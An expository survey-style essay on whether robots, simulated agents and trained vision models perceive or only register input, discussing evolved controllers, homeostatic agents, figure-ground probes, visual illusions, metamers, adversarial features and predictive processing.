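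When Husbands and colleagues at the University of Sussex evolved their triangle robot, they also let evolution select which parts of the camera image its controller used. The camera hung from a frame that moved it around a small arena as if it were on wheels. A controller that uses only two pixels cannot hold a picture of a triangle, so it has to detect the shape from how those pixels change as it moves.

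Suppose the triangle is 20 centimetres wide and 30 high, and the two pixels look at points on the wall 9 centimetres apart, one above the other. The triangle's left side slopes inwards by 10 centimetres over its full height, so as the robot turns to the right, the lower point reaches white paper 3 centimetres before the upper one. At the vertical side of a rectangle, both points reach white together. A robot that turns until the lower pixel is white and the upper one is dark, and then drives forward, will approach the triangle but not the rectangle. One of the evolved controllers worked roughly this way.

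The trick also shows how little the robot distinguished. It would drive towards a rectangular sheet that had slipped and hung at an angle. Movement let it make a useful distinction, but its two pixels contained no figure with its own edges on a ground, so its input was not organised in the Gestalt psychologists' sense.

Randall Beer analysed a simulated agent in much more detail in 2003. The agent slides left and right along a floor and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds that fall towards it. Seven distance-measuring rays fan out over 30 degrees. Its 14-unit network has seven units for the rays, five in between and two for movement. Each unit's activity persists and changes over time, so the same ray readings can have different effects at different moments. The best evolved agent scored about 97 per cent of the maximum on random trials. It centred the object, swept from side to side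 beneath it, and then either settled under it or moved away.

A simplified calculation shows why centring helps. The circles are 30 units across, and the diamonds, with sides of 30 units, are about 42 units from corner to corner. Suppose the rays start from one point, 5 degrees apart, and the object's centre is 100 units away.

| Position of the object | Rays a circle blocks | Rays a diamond blocks |
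|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 3 | 5 |
| 2.5 degrees to one side | 4 | 4 |

A small movement can thus turn a useless count into a clear one. Beer also swapped the object for one of the other shape while it was falling. The agent treated the object according to its new shape if the swap came early and its old shape if it came late. For swaps in between, the outcome varied, so the agent did not decide what the object was at any single moment.

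Beer's agent is often cited as a case in which perception happens in the whole loop of brain, body and surroundings, and this agent did work that way. It evolved to use movement because movement was available and worked, but the task did not require it. The rays also measure distance, so a motionless device could probably learn to use the full set of readings to tell the shapes apart.

### Active and passive robots

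In 2005, Mototaka Suzuki, Dario Floreano and Di Paolo compared active and passive movement in a robot version of the kitten carousel. The robot had a camera and a network in which some connections were evolved and others changed as the robot moved. The changing connections followed a Hebbian rule, which strengthens links between units that are active together, and they determined which patterns of light the network's visual units responded to. While these responses formed, either the robot's own controller moved it (the active condition) or its movements were imposed from outside (the passive condition).

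The visual units came to respond to significantly different patterns in the two conditions, and the robots later behaved differently too. But a Hebbian rule working on pictures depends only on the pictures, not on who caused the movement. If two robots with the same starting connections received the same pictures in the same order, their visual units should develop in the same way. The results therefore don't show that a robot must act in order to learn to see.

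The robots' movements therefore probably mattered because they determined which pictures the robots saw. A robot that turns towards some parts of a room and away from others gets training data that fits what its controller does. Held and Hein's linkage, by contrast, showed the carried kitten much the same stripes as its partner saw. The robot experiment is good evidence that behaviour shapes what a visual system learns, but it does not rule out learning from a recording. It suggests that a recording will be most useful to a robot that moves as the recording camera did.

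### Recovering from inverted vision

In 2000, Di Paolo reported a simulated robot that recovered after he swapped its left and right light sensors. Its task was to approach a series of lamps. It had two wheels and a small network in which each unit had a preferred range of activity. A rule changed a unit's incoming connections only while its activity was outside that range. The cybernetician Ross Ashby had proposed this general principle decades earlier.

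Artificial evolution selected robots for approaching lamps and for keeping their units within range, but never exposed them to swapped sensors. After the swap, the robots at first steered away from the lamps. This disruption pushed units out of their ranges, which triggered changes in the connections. Some robots eventually settled into steering towards the lamps again.

The mechanism does not measure whether the robot is reaching a lamp, so it is not obvious why stable units should restore the right behaviour. A robot could in principle ignore the lamps while all its units stayed in range. Selecting for both stability and approaching lamps seems to have linked the two in the successful robots, but it did not guarantee that link.

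The robot's recovery is relevant to the dispute over inverting goggles because it shows that behaviour can adapt without an inner picture that has to turn the right way round. It cannot show whether the people who wore Kohler's goggles came to see the world differently or only learned to move through it better.

A unit outside its preferred range suffers no damage, so the ranges don't put anything at stake for the robot, though they may seem to because it reacts when its internal state leaves them. The robot changes its connections because it follows a rule, and the opposite rule would have been just as easy to write.

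### Simulated needs

Recent agents connect internal variables to reward. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, an agent has variables such as energy and water, each with a target value. Its reward at each step is the amount by which it has moved closer to its targets:

reward = distance from the targets before the step − distance after it

Suppose an agent is 3 units short of energy and 4 short of water. In the simplest version, its distance from the targets is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A meal worth 3 units removes the energy shortage and leaves a distance of 4, so the reward is 1. A second identical meal takes its energy 3 units above the target, so the distance returns to 5 and the reward is −1. The same food is first good for the agent and then bad, just as the hutch lamp attracted or repelled a tortoise depending on its battery.

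Naoto Yoshida and colleagues scaled up this method in 2024 with deep neural networks and simulated bodies. Their trained agents behaved differently depending on their internal state. When they gave an agent simulated vision, the parts of the image that most affected it were relevant to its survival in the simulation. An internal variable can evidently shape what an artificial system picks out in its input, which is part of what Uexküll meant by an Umwelt.

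Whether such a variable is a need depends partly on whether a simulated need is a real one. Defenders of these agents can say that needing is like adding, which a simulated calculator really does. If certain values must stay within limits for a system to carry on, the system needs them, whatever it is made of. An enactivist will say that needing requires a real body that really falls apart, so a simulated agent no more has needs than a simulated storm makes anyone wet.

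As with the robot and the bacterium, we can ask what happens when a simulated agent runs out of energy. A typical simulation ends the trial, but the programmer could delete that rule and the agent would carry on at zero energy with its network intact. Nobody can delete a bacterium's dependence on energy this way, because the bacterium uses energy to rebuild the parts with which it finds more. Walter's tortoise falls in between, since it stopped when it ran out of power even though no rule required it to.

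A simulation could come closer to the bacterium if random connections in an agent's network kept failing and the agent had to spend energy to repair them. An agent that failed to eat would then lose the ability to find food, so the simulation would not need a separate rule for when it dies. A programmer would still have written the decay, but the same is true of every other fact about the agent's world. Someone who still denied that the agent needed food would have to argue from the fact that it is simulated, since its energy and its network would depend on each other.

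### Artificial interactionism

Guillermin and Georgeon (2022), in *Artificial Interactionism*, start from perception rather than need. They object to what they call isolated perception, in which the processes that produce a robot's percepts are independent of those that determine its actions. By this definition, a camera with a powerful neural network still has isolated perception if it only passes its results to a separate decision-making program.

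One of their examples is a program that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. The example is doubtful because training on the game's score also shaped the layers that processed the pixels, so the program's perception was not independent of how it chose its actions. The complaint applies better to a vision module that engineers train once and then attach to a robot.

Their alternative reverses the usual order of sensing and acting. The agent's basic unit is an interaction, which combines a movement with an expected result:

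1. The agent chooses an interaction it intends, such as moving forward and touching something.
2. It tries to carry this out, and receives the interaction that actually took place, perhaps moving forward and touching nothing.
3. If the two match, the attempt has succeeded. In either case, the agent records what happened.
4. It stores pairs of successive interactions, then pairs of those pairs, and so on. When recent events match the start of a stored sequence, the rest of the sequence becomes a candidate for what to do next.

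The agent's intentions and inputs come from the same set, so it never receives a bare observation. Its input therefore includes expectations of Husserl's "if I move this way" kind from the start.

Guillermin and Georgeon demonstrate the approach with simulated sharks in a basin. Each shark can push itself forwards, left or right, and has 12 visual pixels spanning 180 degrees. Possible results include bumping into a block, eating a violet tile, touching another shark, and getting closer to a coloured object. The sharks learn which objects allow which interactions. One shark's spatial memory keeps a record of a violet tile after the tile has left its field of view, which is a modest kind of organisation.

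The design still contains isolated perception, but at a lower level. A fixed subprogram can compute the result of an interaction before the learning system receives it, and recognising that a patch of colour is growing is already a simple form of perception. Guillermin and Georgeon also build space and time into the architecture, although they ask whether an agent could do without a built-in notion of space.

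They describe the sharks as intrinsically motivated because nobody specifies a state of the world they must reach. But the designer gives each result a positive or negative value in advance. A shark seeks violet tiles because eating has a positive value, not because it is running out of energy. As with the triangles and rectangles, the designer could swap the values for eating and bumping without making the sharks worse off.

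### *Same World, Differently Given*

In the homeostatic agents, an internal variable changes what an input is worth. In *Same World, Differently Given*, Pae (2026) asks whether an agent's history can change how it encodes the input. The agent is in a 23-by-7 grid and receives eight numbers, one for each neighbouring cell. The numbers are noisier on the left of the grid than on the right. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. It gets no external reward and learns by predicting its next observation.

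Pae first trained the agent's encoder and its rule for choosing actions, then froze both. The encoder turns the eight observed numbers into 16. A slow variable called g, a list of 12 numbers that carries over from step to step, then adjusts each of the 16:

adjusted value = (1 + γ) × encoder's value + β

The scale γ and the shift β both depend on g. If the encoder produces 0.5 and β is 0.1, the adjusted value is 0.7 when γ is 0.2 but 0.4 when γ is −0.4. The frozen encoder's output is the same in both cases, so only g can account for the difference.

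After each step, the agent mixes the old g with a newly computed candidate:

new g = (1 − α) × old g + α × candidate

The number α is the agent's plasticity. A small network calculates it from the adjusted input, the agent's recent action, its recent prediction errors and g, and keeps it between 0.03 and 0.30. The share of g carried over directly falls below half after two steps when α is 0.30, and after 14 steps when α is 0.05.

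Pae gave the agents three blocks of 50 episodes. In the mixed schedule, the middle block contained 15-step disturbances that made the left side look less noisy and the right side noisier, though the grid itself never changed. A second schedule had no disturbances, and a third had them in every block. Pae ran each schedule 30 times, using five separately trained agents.

To test the encoding, Pae compared the results for 25 fixed observations under different values of g. The adjusted values differed between a g taken from the end of a run and a g set to zero. The scales also differed before and after the disturbances, and some changed sign. This shows that the mechanism works as designed, since g can change how the agent encodes the same input.

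It is less certain that the disturbances caused a lasting change, because g also develops during undisturbed training. The direct comparison of the schedules uses plasticity, α, which fell between the first and third blocks by a median of 0.003 without disturbances and 0.044 in the mixed schedule. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.028 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.058, p = 0.075). An earlier version of the paper presented the lasting effect as a finding, but the July 2026 revision calls it a trend and says that five trained agents are too few to confirm it.

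In another control, Pae fixed α instead of letting the agent regulate it. At 0.80, the size of g stayed roughly flat because the agent overwrote most of g at every step. At 0.05, g kept growing. When the agent regulated α itself, g grew and then levelled off. Pae describes the growth at 0.05 as unbounded, but each new g is an average of the old one and a candidate, so g can keep growing only if the candidates keep growing too.

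Pae also acknowledges that the 25 observations mostly varied the encoder's output along a single dimension, so the reorganisation amounts to rotating and rescaling one main axis, and that no control switched off the adjustment of the encoder's output while leaving the rest of the system running. Pae presents the measured quantities as computational analogues of a perspective, not as evidence that the agent has one in the phenomenological sense.

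Even simple devices can have a history that alters their encoding. After pointing at a bright window, a camera with automatic exposure briefly records a dim room as darker than it otherwise would. Unlike the camera, Pae's agent learns how to adjust its encoding and regulates how fast its slow variable changes. An ordinary recurrent network, which feeds its own past state back into its calculations, also responds to its history. Pae accepts that a large enough recurrent network could reproduce the agent's dynamics, and claims only to have separated the ingredients so that researchers can measure or remove them one at a time.

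The agents' behaviour hardly changed between the first and third blocks of the mixed schedule. The share of time they spent in different parts of the grid shifted by a median of 3 per cent. Freezing the rule for choosing actions partly explains this, though the rule still received the adjusted values and could have produced different movements. On Uexküll's account, a cue belongs to an animal's Umwelt through the act it triggers, so a new encoding that leads to the same acts would not create a new Umwelt. Pae leaves open whether the agents would act differently if they could keep learning how to act.

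## How trained vision models group and distinguish what they receive

Pae's agent was small enough for its designer to know what each number in it was for. A modern vision model has millions or billions of weights, and training sets them without anyone deciding which differences between pictures the model should respond to. Researchers therefore study these models much as psychologists study animals, by showing them specially made pictures and recording the responses, but unlike psychologists, they can often also read every number inside the model.

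### Combining local inputs

A convolutional network, the dominant type of image classifier in the 2010s, moves small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds the products. Suppose a 3-by-3 filter has −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. Its output is 0 over an evenly grey area, because the products cancel. Over an edge with a brightness of 10 on the left and 200 on the right, its output is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. A second layer of 3-by-3 filters takes these outputs as its input, so each of its own outputs depends on a 5-by-5 area of the picture. This area grows with every layer. In VGG-16, a well-known network from 2014, it is about 200 pixels across at the last filters, nearly the width of the whole picture.

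A vision transformer doesn't have to build up in this way, because any patch can draw on any other in the first layer. For each patch, a step called attention scores all the patches and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. In the example of the dog behind the picket fence, if a brown patch's scores are 2 for itself, 2 for a brown patch beyond the picket and 0 for the picket, the shares are in the ratio e² : e² : 1, or about 47, 47 and 6 per cent. The patch's new list of numbers is then mostly a mix of information from the two brown patches, with little from the picket.

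The scores that look like grouping might reflect only shared colour, in which case the network would merge two brown dogs as readily as two parts of one dog. To organise its input, the network should treat a patch according to which object it belongs to, even where colour and texture give no clue.

### Figure and ground

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether 25 pretrained networks distinguish the main object in an image from the background. The researchers left each network unchanged and trained a probe, a simple formula that takes the network's numbers for one patch of the image and estimates whether the patch belongs to the object or the background. On ordinary photographs, the best probe was right about 98 per cent of the time. Position explains part of that accuracy, since photographers tend to put the object in the middle. But probes did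 much worse on networks with random weights, so the information comes from training and not from the design alone.

The researchers then filled object and background with random textures or colours and applied the same probes without retraining them. Several networks lost no accuracy. Networks trained purely to name objects mostly lost more. Artificial shapes showed which cues mattered:

- **Surroundedness.** Probes nearly always picked a region enclosed by another as the figure, even when it was an unrecognisable shape away from the centre.
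- **Convexity.** Where a curve divided the picture, most probes favoured the side that bulged outwards.
- **Parallelism.** Probes favoured stripes with parallel edges, but some simple rules about area and position did about as well.
- **Symmetry.** Probes showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions. Researchers also dispute how much symmetry matters to people.

This is good evidence of organisation by shape, but not of figure and ground in the Gestalt psychologists' sense. The researchers left out every patch that contained an edge between object and background, and they did not test whether the ground continues behind the figure. They also acknowledge that a probe shows only that later layers could use the information. They did not directly compare the results with human perception.

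### Closure and the pattern of mistakes

Closure is the tendency to see an incomplete shape as complete. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out make people see a bright triangle, although most of its edges are not drawn. In 2018, Nicholas Baker and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks do not perceive these illusory contours. Been Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in networks trained on natural scenes, aligned fragments of a triangle produced responses closer to those for a whole triangle than disordered fragments did. They did not find this effect in untrained networks.

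Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with published human data. For closure, models and people assigned each of 80 filled silhouettes to one of 16 categories. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten human observers. Accuracy does not show that a model sees a silhouette as people do, so Athreya and Malladi also measured whether models and people failed on the same pictures.

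Suppose a person and a model each identify 8 of 10 silhouettes correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of pictures. The measure, κ, is their agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible, 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. If both miss the same two pictures, they agree on all ten and κ is 1. If they have no misses in common, they agree on six and κ is (0.60 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = −0.25.

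Only four of the 34 models made mistakes that resembled people's as closely as people's mistakes resembled one another's. All four were commercial models, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest similarity. The median similarity for the other 30 was 78 per cent of the level found between people. CLIP and SigLIP both learned by matching pictures to captions, but CLIP was about as accurate as people and made similar mistakes, while SigLIP was more accurate and shared few of people's mistakes.

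A filled silhouette is a doubtful test of closure because its outline has no gaps to complete. The result is better evidence about recognising shapes without texture. Results for grouping by similarity were more mixed. The models that best matched people in picking the odd colour out of three were not the best at picking the odd object. People reach a limit when a chart has 6 to 12 colours, but no family of models did. The seven small open models that answer in words did poorly on both odd-one-out tasks, although image networks of the kind they are built on did better. The image part of such a model seems to do some grouping that does not affect what the model writes.

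### Illusions in multimodal models

*Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tested over 20 multimodal models on more than 1,000 questions about illusions and visual anomalies and found serious weaknesses. But a model that answers as people do may have learned from textbooks what people say about famous illusions.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate the two. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions, some normal, some with the misleading parts reversed and some with them removed. For example, reversing the short strokes in the Müller-Lyer figure makes the other line look longer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 460,800 one-word answers, with and without reasoning first.

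Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time when asked which line was actually longer, but usually gave it when asked which line looked longer, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. When it was allowed to reason, 85 per cent of its answers that named a side named the illusory one (95% confidence interval 74 to 96). A habit of saying "top" cannot explain this, because the illusory side changed when the figure was reversed. Haiku's answers without reasoning were close to chance.

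The next table gives Sonnet's results with reasoning, after it had been told the truth. For figures with two sides, 50 per cent means no illusion. For yes-or-no figures, the number is how many percentage points more often Sonnet gave the illusory answer for the figure than for the altered control picture, so 0 means no illusion.

| Figure | What people typically report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer lines | One of two equal lines is longer | 100 per cent |
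| Shepard tables | One of two identical table tops is longer | 99 per cent |
| Ponzo lines | The line nearer the meeting point of two slanting lines is longer | 46 per cent |
| Ehrenstein figure | A bright disc fills the gap between radiating lines | +92 points |
| Kanizsa triangle | A bright triangle covers three discs | −21 points |

In the control for the Kanizsa triangle, where the wedges faced outwards and people would see no triangle, both models nearly always reported one. Watanabe takes this as a sign that the models recognised the famous figure and gave its usual answer. Their answers for the Ehrenstein figure, which also has illusory contours, depended much more on what was in the picture.

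Recognition could still explain more of the results than the reversals suggest. A model that detects which way the strokes point and has read that outward strokes make a line look longer would pass the reversal test without any distortion of length. Watanabe accepts that he cannot tell from his data whether the model has an illusion or is drawing on learned descriptions of one, and he collected no human answers. One could instead lengthen the "shorter" line until the model calls the two equal, and repeat this for strokes at many angles. If the model needed the same added length as people do, including on variants nobody has described in print, a memorised rule would be a much less plausible explanation.

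### Metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because each of the eye's three types of cone responds the same way to both. The idea resembles Ay and Löhr's merged world states, but researchers can look for metamers at each stage inside a network.

If a stage in a vision model keeps only the sum of two pixels, a picture with values 8 and 2 gives 10. Noise with values 1 and 5 gives 6, but raising both values by 2 produces a picture with values 3 and 7, which also gives 10. The two pictures are brighter on opposite sides, but no later stage can tell them apart because it receives only the sum.

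Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this with real networks:

1. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network.
2. They started a second picture as random noise.
3. Over 24,000 small steps, they adjusted its pixels to bring its activity A′ closer to the photograph's activity A, reducing ‖A − A′‖ ÷ ‖A‖. The weights stayed fixed.
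4. They kept the picture only if the match was far better than for random pairs of images and the network gave both pictures the same label.

People then saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. They recognised close to 90 per cent of ordinary photographs. They also recognised metamers from early stages, which looked much like the originals. Their accuracy fell almost to chance on metamers from the latest stages of ten standard networks, five of which were trained on larger collections of pictures. Many of these metamers looked like noise, although the network still labelled them "dog" or "chair". Results were similar for two networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

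A network's metamers are images generated to produce nearly the same activity at one of its stages as a natural image does. Four networks trained without labels also produced metamers that people could not recognise, so learning from labels does not explain the problem. Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. Across models and stages, people and other networks largely failed to recognise the same metamers. Each network therefore seems to be insensitive to some differences between images that both people and other networks detect.

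People might also have private metamers, which nobody can generate because nobody can read a brain in enough detail. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training made the networks' metamers much easier to recognise, so private metamers are not an unavoidable result of learning to recognise things. This shows that a recogniser can have fewer private metamers, but it leaves open the number that people have.

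The most effective change was adversarial training, which teaches a network to give adversarial examples their original labels. These are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network mislabel them. The training made late-stage metamers more recognisable, though still less so than photographs. Among networks trained this way, those that best resisted adversarial examples did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers.

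Later work shows that the results depend heavily on the search method. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted a single picture to match several networks in turn. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers even at late stages, as expected if the method cancels each network's peculiarities. Groups of ordinary transformers did not, so the method has not removed the discrepancy for this newer design. Other networks, rather than people, scored how recognisable the metamers were.

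*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different search, which finds pictures that differ more from the original than metamers do. For late stages of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than metamers. The pictures that a network treats alike can evidently include recognisable ones as well as noise. This makes the noise seem less typical, but a single picture that the network classifies as a dog and people cannot recognise is enough to show that the network is insensitive to a difference people rely on.

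### Features that people overlook

Networks ignore some differences, as with metamers, but they also respond to differences that people hardly notice. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a standard ResNet-50.

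This texture bias depends on how a model is trained and how the bias is tested. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87 per cent of the time. Tom Burgert and colleagues argued in 2025 that forcing a choice between conflicting cues had exaggerated the bias. They removed one cue at a time instead, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. Training on restyled pictures reduces the bias, but Feather and colleagues found that it left metamers just as hard to recognise, so the bias does not explain them.

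Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found something stranger in 2019. They asked whether the tiny changes in adversarial examples are meaningless noise or real information about the categories:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on small pictures in ten categories.
2. They took a picture, perhaps of a dog, and made changes too slight for people to notice until the classifier called it a cat.
3. They labelled it "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training pictures, choosing each new label at random.
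4. They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures alone.
5. They tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The new network was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95 per cent after normal training. A person would have learned nothing from the training set. In a stricter version, every dog received the same wrong label, so anyone who learned from the visible animals would have done badly on the test. The network still scored about 44 per cent. The slight changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

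These features are useful for prediction but fragile, because a change too small for people to see can reverse them. It is less clear what they correspond to outside the picture. Some may be fine details of fur. Others may come from how people photographed, shrank and stored the pictures, and would then carry more information about the collection than about cats. Adversarial training discourages reliance on such features, but *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that robust networks still fail on different pictures than people do.

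### What counts as similar

Researchers can also test which objects a system treats as alike. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one that fits least. For a network, researchers compare its internal numbers for the three pictures, find the closest pair and count the remaining picture as the odd one out.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects and 20 million choices derived from VGG-16. They looked for a short list of dimensions that would predict the choices, scoring each object zero or higher on every dimension. They needed 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human dimensions mostly concerned what things are, such as food or animals. More of the network's dimensions concerned how things look,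 such as being round, green or stringy, or mixed the two. Only two raters sorted the dimensions into these kinds, but an independent analysis of the wording gave a similar result, as did four other networks.

VGG-16 is an old network, and how a model is trained affects its choices a great deal. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that making classifiers larger did not consistently bring their choices closer to people's, but training on captions or more varied pictures did. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues gave the task to ChatGPT-3.5 and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early multimodal model, and found 66 dimensions for each that aligned closely with people's. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions for human judgements, including "food-related", "circular or round"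 and "white". ChatGPT-3.5 accepted only text, so a system can agree with people about which objects are alike without receiving pictures of them.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They extracted 50 dimensions from each model and measured how often each dimension recurred in the others. People found 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with only 4 per cent of the most shared ones, which usually grouped pictures by meaning. Models with more shared dimensions also predicted human judgements better. The less shared dimensions still contributed about as much as the more shared ones to which pictures a model treated as similar.

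Two systems can also agree about broad similarities and still respond to different small changes. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find the slight distortions that a set of models respond to most differently. Agreement on odd-one-out judgments therefore does not rule out the fragile features that Ilyas found.

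### Constancy

Burge holds that perceiving requires constancy. Constancy is difficult for a surface's lightness because the light reaching a camera is the illumination multiplied by the share the surface reflects. Grey paper that reflects 0.4 of the light under a lamp of 100 units sends back 40 units, and so does white paper that reflects 0.8 under a lamp of 50 units. The surroundings can provide the information needed to tell the papers apart. If both lie on a table that reflects half the light, the table sends back 50 units in the first case and 25 in the second, so the grey paper is darker than the table and the white paper is lighter.

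In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot and Akbarinia (2020) trained networks to identify 1,600 surface colours on computer-drawn objects under 278 kinds of natural light. The networks achieved high colour constancy, which fell as the researchers removed cues from the scene. To achieve this constancy, one network design represented colours along the three dimensions of human colour vision, while others used a more complex arrangement.

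*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared how well a network and people could pick out the colourless object in a virtual room. Both did well with all the cues present, and both got worse in a similar pattern when the researchers removed the information in the object's immediate surroundings or in the average colour of the scene.

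These networks meet the constancy part of Burge's criterion for colour, and they can be wrong about a surface as well as about the light reaching the camera. But because they were trained to report surface colour, the results show only that a network can acquire constancy, not that an ordinary classifier or multimodal model has it.

Size constancy has attracted less attention. Psychologists often explain the Ponzo illusion as size constancy misapplied to a flat drawing. Sonnet showed no sign of that illusion, but it did show the Shepard illusion, which also depends on apparent depth. For a more direct test, researchers could show a network plain posts of different heights at distances that make their images equally tall. They could check whether a probe trained on some scenes can predict the posts' real heights in others. People would be a poor choice because a network could tell a child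 from an adult by the face.

### A different world or a mistake

One could take this as evidence that networks have a sensory world of their own. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people cannot, and nobody calls the bee's response an error. Ilyas's features likewise predict something real about the pictures, and changing the labels would not remove them. The network can make the distinction regardless of whether its response counts as an error for a given task.

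The opposing view is that people built these systems to recognise dogs, so a system that labels noise "dog" has failed. This view fits the metamers better than it fits the fragile features. Many different networks can perform well on the training pictures while responding differently to everything else. The strange metamers vary from network to network, as one would expect of side effects that training never corrected, whereas bees of one species broadly share their sensitivity to ultraviolet.

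To decide between these readings in a particular case, it would help to test whether a feature still predicts cats in pictures taken with other cameras and stored in other ways. If it does, it probably tracks something about cats, and if not, it was a quirk of the collection. The case for a distinct world would also be stronger if separately trained networks came to rely on the same feature, or if one system used it for several purposes. The markings on a flower guide a bee to nectar, but an ordinary classifier's label has no effect on the next picture it receives. Even a feature that passed these tests would therefore give the classifier at most half of Uexküll's functional circle. Installing the classifier in a robot that steered by the feature could supply the other half.

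None of these tests would show that anything appears to the model. A person can say that two metameric lights look the same to her, and there is good reason to think she has experiences. The evidence that two pictures are metamers for a network is that they produce matching lists of numbers. A camera chip has metamers in the same sense, because lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same red, green and blue readings. A multimodal model can also say that the line "looks longer", but it learned from text written by people to whom the line did look longer.

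## Prediction in video models and robots

A model that labels still pictures has no need to anticipate anything. Many video models do, because their developers train them to predict missing or future parts of a recording. But "anticipation" covers at least three abilities, and a system can have one without the others. Suppose a ball rolls out from behind a parked van towards a delivery robot:

- **What comes next.** The robot might predict where the ball will be in a second.
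- **What comes next if I move.** It might predict that the ball will shift to the right in its camera image if it turns left.
- **What comes next that bears on me.** It might predict that the ball will jam its wheel and leave it stranded.

Husserl's account of walking round a cup concerned expectations about one's own movement. Enactivists care most about expectations that bear on the system itself.

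### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is a theory on which the brain perceives by guessing what is causing its input and correcting the guesses. *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* describes the main parts of the cycle:

1. A higher level of the brain sends a prediction down to the level below.
2. The lower level compares the prediction with the signals it receives.
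3. The difference, known as the prediction error, goes back up.
4. The brain reduces the error either by changing its estimate or by prompting a movement that brings the input into line with the prediction.

*Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* gives a simple rule for changing the estimate:

change in estimate = η × ε

Here ε is the prediction error (the observed input minus the predicted input), and η is a learning rate that sets how far each error shifts the estimate. Suppose a robot estimates that a wall is 10 metres away, its sensor reads 14 metres, and η is 0.5:

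- **Step 1.** The error is 14 − 10 = 4, so the estimate rises by 0.5 × 4 = 2, to 12 metres.
- **Step 2.** The error is now 14 − 12 = 2, so the estimate rises by 1, to 13 metres.

Further steps bring the estimate closer to 14. In fog, the robot should give its sensor readings less weight by using a smaller η. With η at 0.1, the first step would raise the estimate only to 10.4. The robot could also keep its estimate and drive forward 4 metres, until the sensor read 10. Theorists use the term "active inference" for reducing the error in this way.

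*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) explains how networks of very simple units could do the framework's calculations and learn by a Hebbian rule. That makes the theory biologically plausible, but correcting errors is too common to distinguish sensing from registering. A thermostat also corrects errors, and one could say that it "predicts" 20 degrees and turns on the heating to make the prediction true.

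The word "prediction" can also mislead, because the robot estimates where the wall is now and the rule doesn't refer to the future. To anticipate, a system also needs some way to take account of how things change.

### Does anticipating movement require an inner model?

In 2014, the neuroscientist Anil Seth used predictive processing to explain what it means to master sensorimotor contingencies. *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework* explains that, on this view, the brain's predictive models include the perceiver as part of the world. Seth proposed that these models predict how the input would change under many possible movements, including ones the person never makes. For example, someone looking at a tomato has a model of how it would look from the left, from above and close up.

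Seth proposed that an object seems really present when the brain has many predictions about how its appearance would change if the person moved. Some people with synaesthesia see a colour whenever they read a certain letter, but the colour does not usually seem to belong to a real object. Seth attributes this to their brains having few predictions about how the colour would change if they moved.

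Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar, in *Perceptual presence enacted*, reply that none of this requires an inner model. They agree that a perceiver must be sensitive to regularities in its surroundings. But the planets, like Hutto's falling rock, follow physical laws without containing a description of them, and they think a perceiver can likewise be attuned to a tree without representing it. An attuned animal can still make mistakes, such as lunging at a fly's reflection in a pond, but failing to catch anything soon corrects the error. The tree itself supports the experience of it, while a synaesthetic colour can persist because nothing counteracts it, and they think this difference can explain why only the tree seems present.

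The comparison with planets has a weakness because a planet cannot make mistakes about gravity and learn from them. An animal can learn to ignore reflections, so something in it must change. Myin and colleagues could accept this but deny that the change amounts to a description of ponds. In *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, Di Paolo (2014) distinguishes mastery that consists only of states inside the agent from mastery that also depends on the world, and urges Seth to emphasize the world's role more.

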